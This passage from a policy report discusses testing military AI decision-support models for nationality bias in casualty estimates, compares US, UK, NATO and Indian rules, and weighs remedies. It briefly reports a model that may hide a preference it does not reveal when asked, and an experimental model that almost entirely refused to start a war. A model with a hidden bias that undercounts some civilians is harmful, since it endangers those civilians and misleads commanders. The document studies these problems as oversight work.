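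A good average should not excuse serious faults in individual cases. If the planner recommends approval in 18 of 20 runs when the workers are of nationality X and in 3 of 20 when they are of nationality Y, someone should examine that case, even if an opposite gap in another case cancels it out in the average. Chance would almost never produce a gap that wide, even in a test with thousands of cases. Much smaller gaps can arise by chance, so the auditor should rerun the cases that show them before drawing a conclusion.

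Withdrawing a planner that fails the test could make matters worse if officers working alone have a larger bias. To measure their bias, officers could assess the same case files, but an officer who saw both versions of a case would quickly realise what the test was about. Each officer would have to see only one version, which loses much of the benefit of pairing. A fair comparison would therefore probably need more cases than the test of the planner.

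## Official testing, supplier evaluations and ways to reduce the effect

Public rules in the United States, Britain and NATO do not appear to require anyone to vary the nationality of the civilians near a target and compare a model's answers. Some do require a check for bias, and a test office that wanted to include nationality could usually find authority to do so. The US government replaced or reopened many of its rules in 2026.

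### American rules before and after fielding

The best-known American rule on military AI covers little decision-support software. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing before a weapon enters service and further testing after changes. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", such as planning software that only drafts casualty estimates. The boundary is less clear when the software is part of a weapon. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing targets to an operator and prioritising those the operator has selected, so it could cover a ranking tool built into a drone's control station but not the same tool on a planner's laptop.

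The directive repeats the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, including a commitment to take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". It instructs officials to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements" but sets no bias test. Testers could still address nationality indirectly, through the directive's definition of an unintended engagement, which includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows. A weapon that undercounted civilians of some nationalities could cause such damage.

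In June 2026 the president gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised version by early December. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That change would probably bring much decision support under the directive's testing rules, but the rules still wouldn't require testers to vary nationality.

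The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) has guidance that covers decision support. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* is open to any AI project. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a version for generative AI, with 33 extra tools and a guide to whether generative AI suits a given task. Neither version sets a standard that a system must pass. The original toolkit left benchmarks and test metrics to later versions, and Potomac Officers Club's *The Pentagon’s CDAO Has Issued the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Toolkit*, citing a Pentagon release, described that toolkit as voluntary.

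It is unclear how much of this guidance still applies. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with a strategy that puts speed first. The strategy calls for new models to reach users within 30 days of public release. It also lists testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

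The same strategy gave the CDAO until April to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a main criterion for buying models. The benchmarks would be a kind of bias test, but the strategy does not define objectivity, and its stated concern is "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. A comment in R Street's *Tech leader* raises the question of what objectivity could mean when a model recommends targeting priorities. This is a good question because a draft that calls the workers' dormitory "a compound" might pass any test of truthfulness.

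In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* rescinded the 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its guidance, which had instructed agencies to look for and reduce harmful bias in high-impact uses. The new memorandum bars "ideological bias" and orders standard test methods within 120 days. It does not call for a test of nationality bias, though one could already exist in a classified document, since officials will publish the methods only "where appropriate".

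Congress has written the most promising requirement. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The framework must cover performance, testing procedures and compliance with ethical principles, and it applies whether or not the software is part of a weapon. But it isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year. Maven easily meets that threshold, but a specialised tool used only by a 20-person targeting cell would not. At the pace the strategy requires, a headquarters could adopt and replace several models before the first assessment.

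Committees in both chambers approved drafts of the next defence act in June. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate version would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would create a repository for failures and near misses. Those records would help anyone looking for a nationality effect, if the final law required them for tools that only advise. The Senate draft assigns much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut by two-thirds.

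### Britain, NATO and India

Britain has the clearest duty to look for bias. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, governs the ministry's development and use of AI in general, so it covers decision support. *Bias and Harm Mitigation Analysis* (Kennedy-Long, 2026), a compliance document for a military training product, quotes its wording. Paragraph 69 of JSP 936 requires an analysis of data, algorithms and models for "unwanted bias that may lead to unintentional harms", and paragraph 70 requires monitoring and mitigation where such harms may arise, so the duty continues after fielding.

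Neither paragraph names nationality. JSP 936 has a second part, an ethical risk assessment toolkit, which may be more specific, but *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry's laboratory, describes it as unavailable to the public. The duty's value also depends on the quality of the analysis. According to a notice in Kennedy-Long's document, the product under assessment, which runs on Claude, helped write the document, and a named person then signed it off. That may be harmless for a training product, but for a strike planner it would be a poor way to find a preference the model does not reveal when asked.

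NATO's AI strategy, revised in 2024, includes a principle of minimising unintended bias and aims for an alliance-wide testing system, but it covers AI in general and doesn't prescribe a test. In October 2024, India launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in its armed forces, with fairness as one of five principles. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so member states are left with national rules and advice such as the European Defence Agency's *TAID White Paper* (2025).

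The table applies the same three questions to each set of rules.

| Rules | Do they cover decision support? | Do they require a bias test? | Would the test vary nationality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon | A principle, with no set test | Only if a tester chose to |
| CDAO toolkits | Yes | No, the original toolkit is voluntary | Left to each project |
| US objectivity benchmarks | Yes, when the Pentagon buys a model | Yes, for "objectivity" | The strategy doesn't mention it |
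| US Section 1533 | Yes, above 500 users | Probably, through ethical principles | Depends on a framework due in June 2027 |
| UK JSP 936 | Yes | Yes, an analysis of unwanted bias | Paragraphs 69 and 70 leave it open |
| NATO strategy | Yes | A principle, with no set test | Left to allies |
| Indian framework | Yes, in general terms | Fairness is a criterion | Not in the principles |

### What the suppliers test

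Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political even-handedness in late 2025, but neither test was designed to find a nationality effect. Anthropic's November test used 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same help from opposite political sides, such as an essay for and against a party's health policy. A grading model judged whether both answers were equally thorough and willing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic repeated the test for later models, including Claude Opus 4.5.

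OpenAI's October test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrased in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader checked the models' answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and political opinions presented as the model's own. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed any political bias. That figure is low mostly because people rarely ask ChatGPT about politics, so it doesn't indicate how often bias would appear in a headquarters where nearly every question concerns a war.

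Both tests concentrate on American politics, as the companies acknowledged. Anthropic's design is closer to a country swap test because it compares matched pairs, but it scores how well the model engages with each request. If a planner drafted two equally careful assessments of the warehouse, one with eight expected deaths and the other with 12, this kind of grader could mark them perfectly even-handed.

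### Why the classified version may behave differently

Even a good result on a public model would be weak evidence about the version on a classified network. Anthropic built its Claude Gov models, announced in June 2025, to refuse less often when given classified material and to better handle languages important to national security. These changes could easily have opposite effects on bias, since fewer refusals could expose a preference that the public version's refusals hide, while better language skills could improve the service a group gets. A military system also has its own standing instructions and databases, and staff may turn off the model's reasoning to get faster answers.

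The public and military versions of a model can also become more different over time. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify a system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a sensible protection against sabotage or a sudden shutdown, but a supplier that corrects a bias in its public model may be unable to make the same correction to the military version without approval.

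Few people can test the classified version. Military test offices can if they have the staff, and so can the supplier's security-cleared engineers where the contract allows it. Congress can ask for briefings, but outside researchers have no general right of access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes the Pentagon's current benchmarking as vendor-led pilot programmes and calls for benchmarks throughout a model's life.

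Sending the test to the model would avoid part of this problem. Outside researchers could write unclassified case files and the code to score them. Military testers would run them on the classified system and release only the size of the effect and its margin of error. The test range that the White House memorandum calls for would be a natural place to run these tests. The public would still have to trust the military to report bad results, and testers would need to keep some files secret so that no supplier could train a model on them.

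### Hiding nationality

Deleting nationality from the reports before the model reads them is less effective than it sounds, because the remaining text can still reveal it. An AI judge could often identify the countries in the *Poli-Bias* scenarios without their names, and a real intelligence report would also contain surnames, dialects and militia names.

Deletion can also remove facts the law requires a commander to consider, for example that a building is a neutral state's embassy or that an aircraft belongs to the enemy. Staff who do not know where the workers come from may write a warning in the wrong language.

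A better arrangement would hide nationality only from the model that estimates harm, which would see "about 20 civilian workers" in "building A". The officers who check targets and write warnings would keep the full reports. Someone would have to prepare the edited version, however, and a second language model given that task could drop the word "embassy" or change "workers" to "men".

In their hiring study, Karvonen and Marks found the directions in a model's internal activity that corresponded to race and sex and neutralised them while the model ran. The gap in interview rates, which had reached 12% in realistic settings, fell to under 1% in most cases and never exceeded 2.5%, with little loss of general ability. This is the best measured result for any remedy discussed here. Nobody seems to have tried the method with nationality in a military task. It needs access to the model's internals,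 which a ministry has for an open model but may not have for a commercial one. It could also make the model worse at tasks where nationality legitimately matters, so a headquarters would want to switch it off for those.

### Taking the arithmetic out of the model

The language model would only extract the number of people in each building, with the report behind each figure, and an ordinary program would calculate expected deaths without regard to who the people are. This takes little effort, and it would stop the model from applying a hidden weight in the calculation itself.

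It does not change the riskier step, in which the model chooses the number. In the warehouse example, reports put 10 to 30 people in the dormitory. Using the low figure instead of the midpoint cuts the estimate for the night strike from 12 deaths to eight, below the casualty threshold of ten.

The program can use the whole range instead of letting the model choose a figure. Expected deaths then run from eight to 16, and a rule that refers any case whose upper figure exceeds ten would send the strike to a higher level whichever number the model would have chosen. This would lead to more referrals, including some for strikes that would probably have killed very few people. The rule also can't help if the model leaves out the report that gave the figure of 30 or doesn't mention the dormitory. A keyword search of the original reports would catch some of those omissions.

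### Instructing or retraining the model

Telling a model to weigh all lives equally is the easiest remedy, but similar general instructions did not prevent bias in the hiring and children's triage studies. A precise instruction may work better, as it did when Yamin and colleagues stated the exact cost ratio they wanted. Telling a model to "give the lowest and highest reported figure for every building" should therefore be more effective than telling it to "be fair", though this is an inference from medicine.

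An instruction about human values could also make the planner useless. One model in Chupilkin's experiment became almost entirely unwilling to start a war. If the planner similarly refused to help with any strike, officers would soon delete the instruction.

Retraining is meant to change the preference itself. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary people who deliberate before they vote. They had a language model play citizens with profiles based on US census data and choose between pairs of outcomes. Then they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the split of votes. On questions it had not seen, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from about 73% to 79%, and its political preferences moved closer to the assembly's.

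The improvement is modest, and the published result concerns political bias rather than the exchange rate between nationalities. The choice of assembly is a bigger problem. Simulated Americans might reproduce the preferences of real ones, who in surveys accepted the deaths of foreign civilians more readily than those of Americans. A vote should not decide the matter anyway, because the proportionality rule does not let a majority discount anyone. For military use, it would make more sense to train on examples written by lawyers, in which the estimate stays the same when only nationality changes.

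Training on the actual task has worked better. In the children's triage study, it cut the share of ratings that changed when an irrelevant line about language was added to about one in twenty. Doing the same for strike planning would require a large set of reliable assessments, and past military files could teach the model the biases of the staff who wrote them. Every retrained version would need a new test, and because new models arrive every few months, the work would never end. In the United States, critics could also attack the retraining as "ideological tuning", but equal treatment of civilians in casualty estimates comes from the law of armed conflict, which the Pentagon accepts as binding.

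### Comparing models and auditing logs

The White House memorandum directs agencies to bring in models from several suppliers, so a headquarters could get the same estimate from more than one. Suppose each of three models has a 30% chance of wrongly using the low figure for the dormitory. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will make this mistake 22% of the time, so a majority vote helps only a little. If they learned the same habit from similar text, they will make the mistake together and the vote will still be wrong 30% of the time. Shared habits are likely, since even the American, Chinese and French models that Chang and colleagues tested rated the same countries lowest.

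Disagreement between models is more useful as a warning. If the three models' errors were independent, all three would be wrong together in only about 3% of cases, but they would disagree in 63%, which is too many for a small cell to investigate. Staff could investigate only the disagreements that cross a casualty threshold or change which option looks least harmful. Running extra models costs much less than the officers' time.

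Auditing logs from systems in service is the only remedy that examines the system in actual use. It could also solve the shortage of realistic test files. Suppose a model had written a draft for each of the roughly 340 daily strikes in the war with Iran, and each strike had civilians nearby. Replaying the drafts overnight with the nationality changed would produce 460 pairs in less than two days, enough to detect a five-point difference in recommendations if the answer changed in 15% of pairs. After 38 days, the audit would have almost 13,000 pairs, enough to detect a one-point difference.

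In practice the audit's yield would be lower, because many targets have no civilians near them, reports about the same town are not independent, and software cannot easily replace every surname and place name in a real intelligence file without creating contradictions. The headquarters would also have to keep full records and a working copy of the model version, and give the results to someone with the authority to suspend the planner. Even a fast audit finds the fault only after some strikes have taken place, so it works best alongside a test before fielding.
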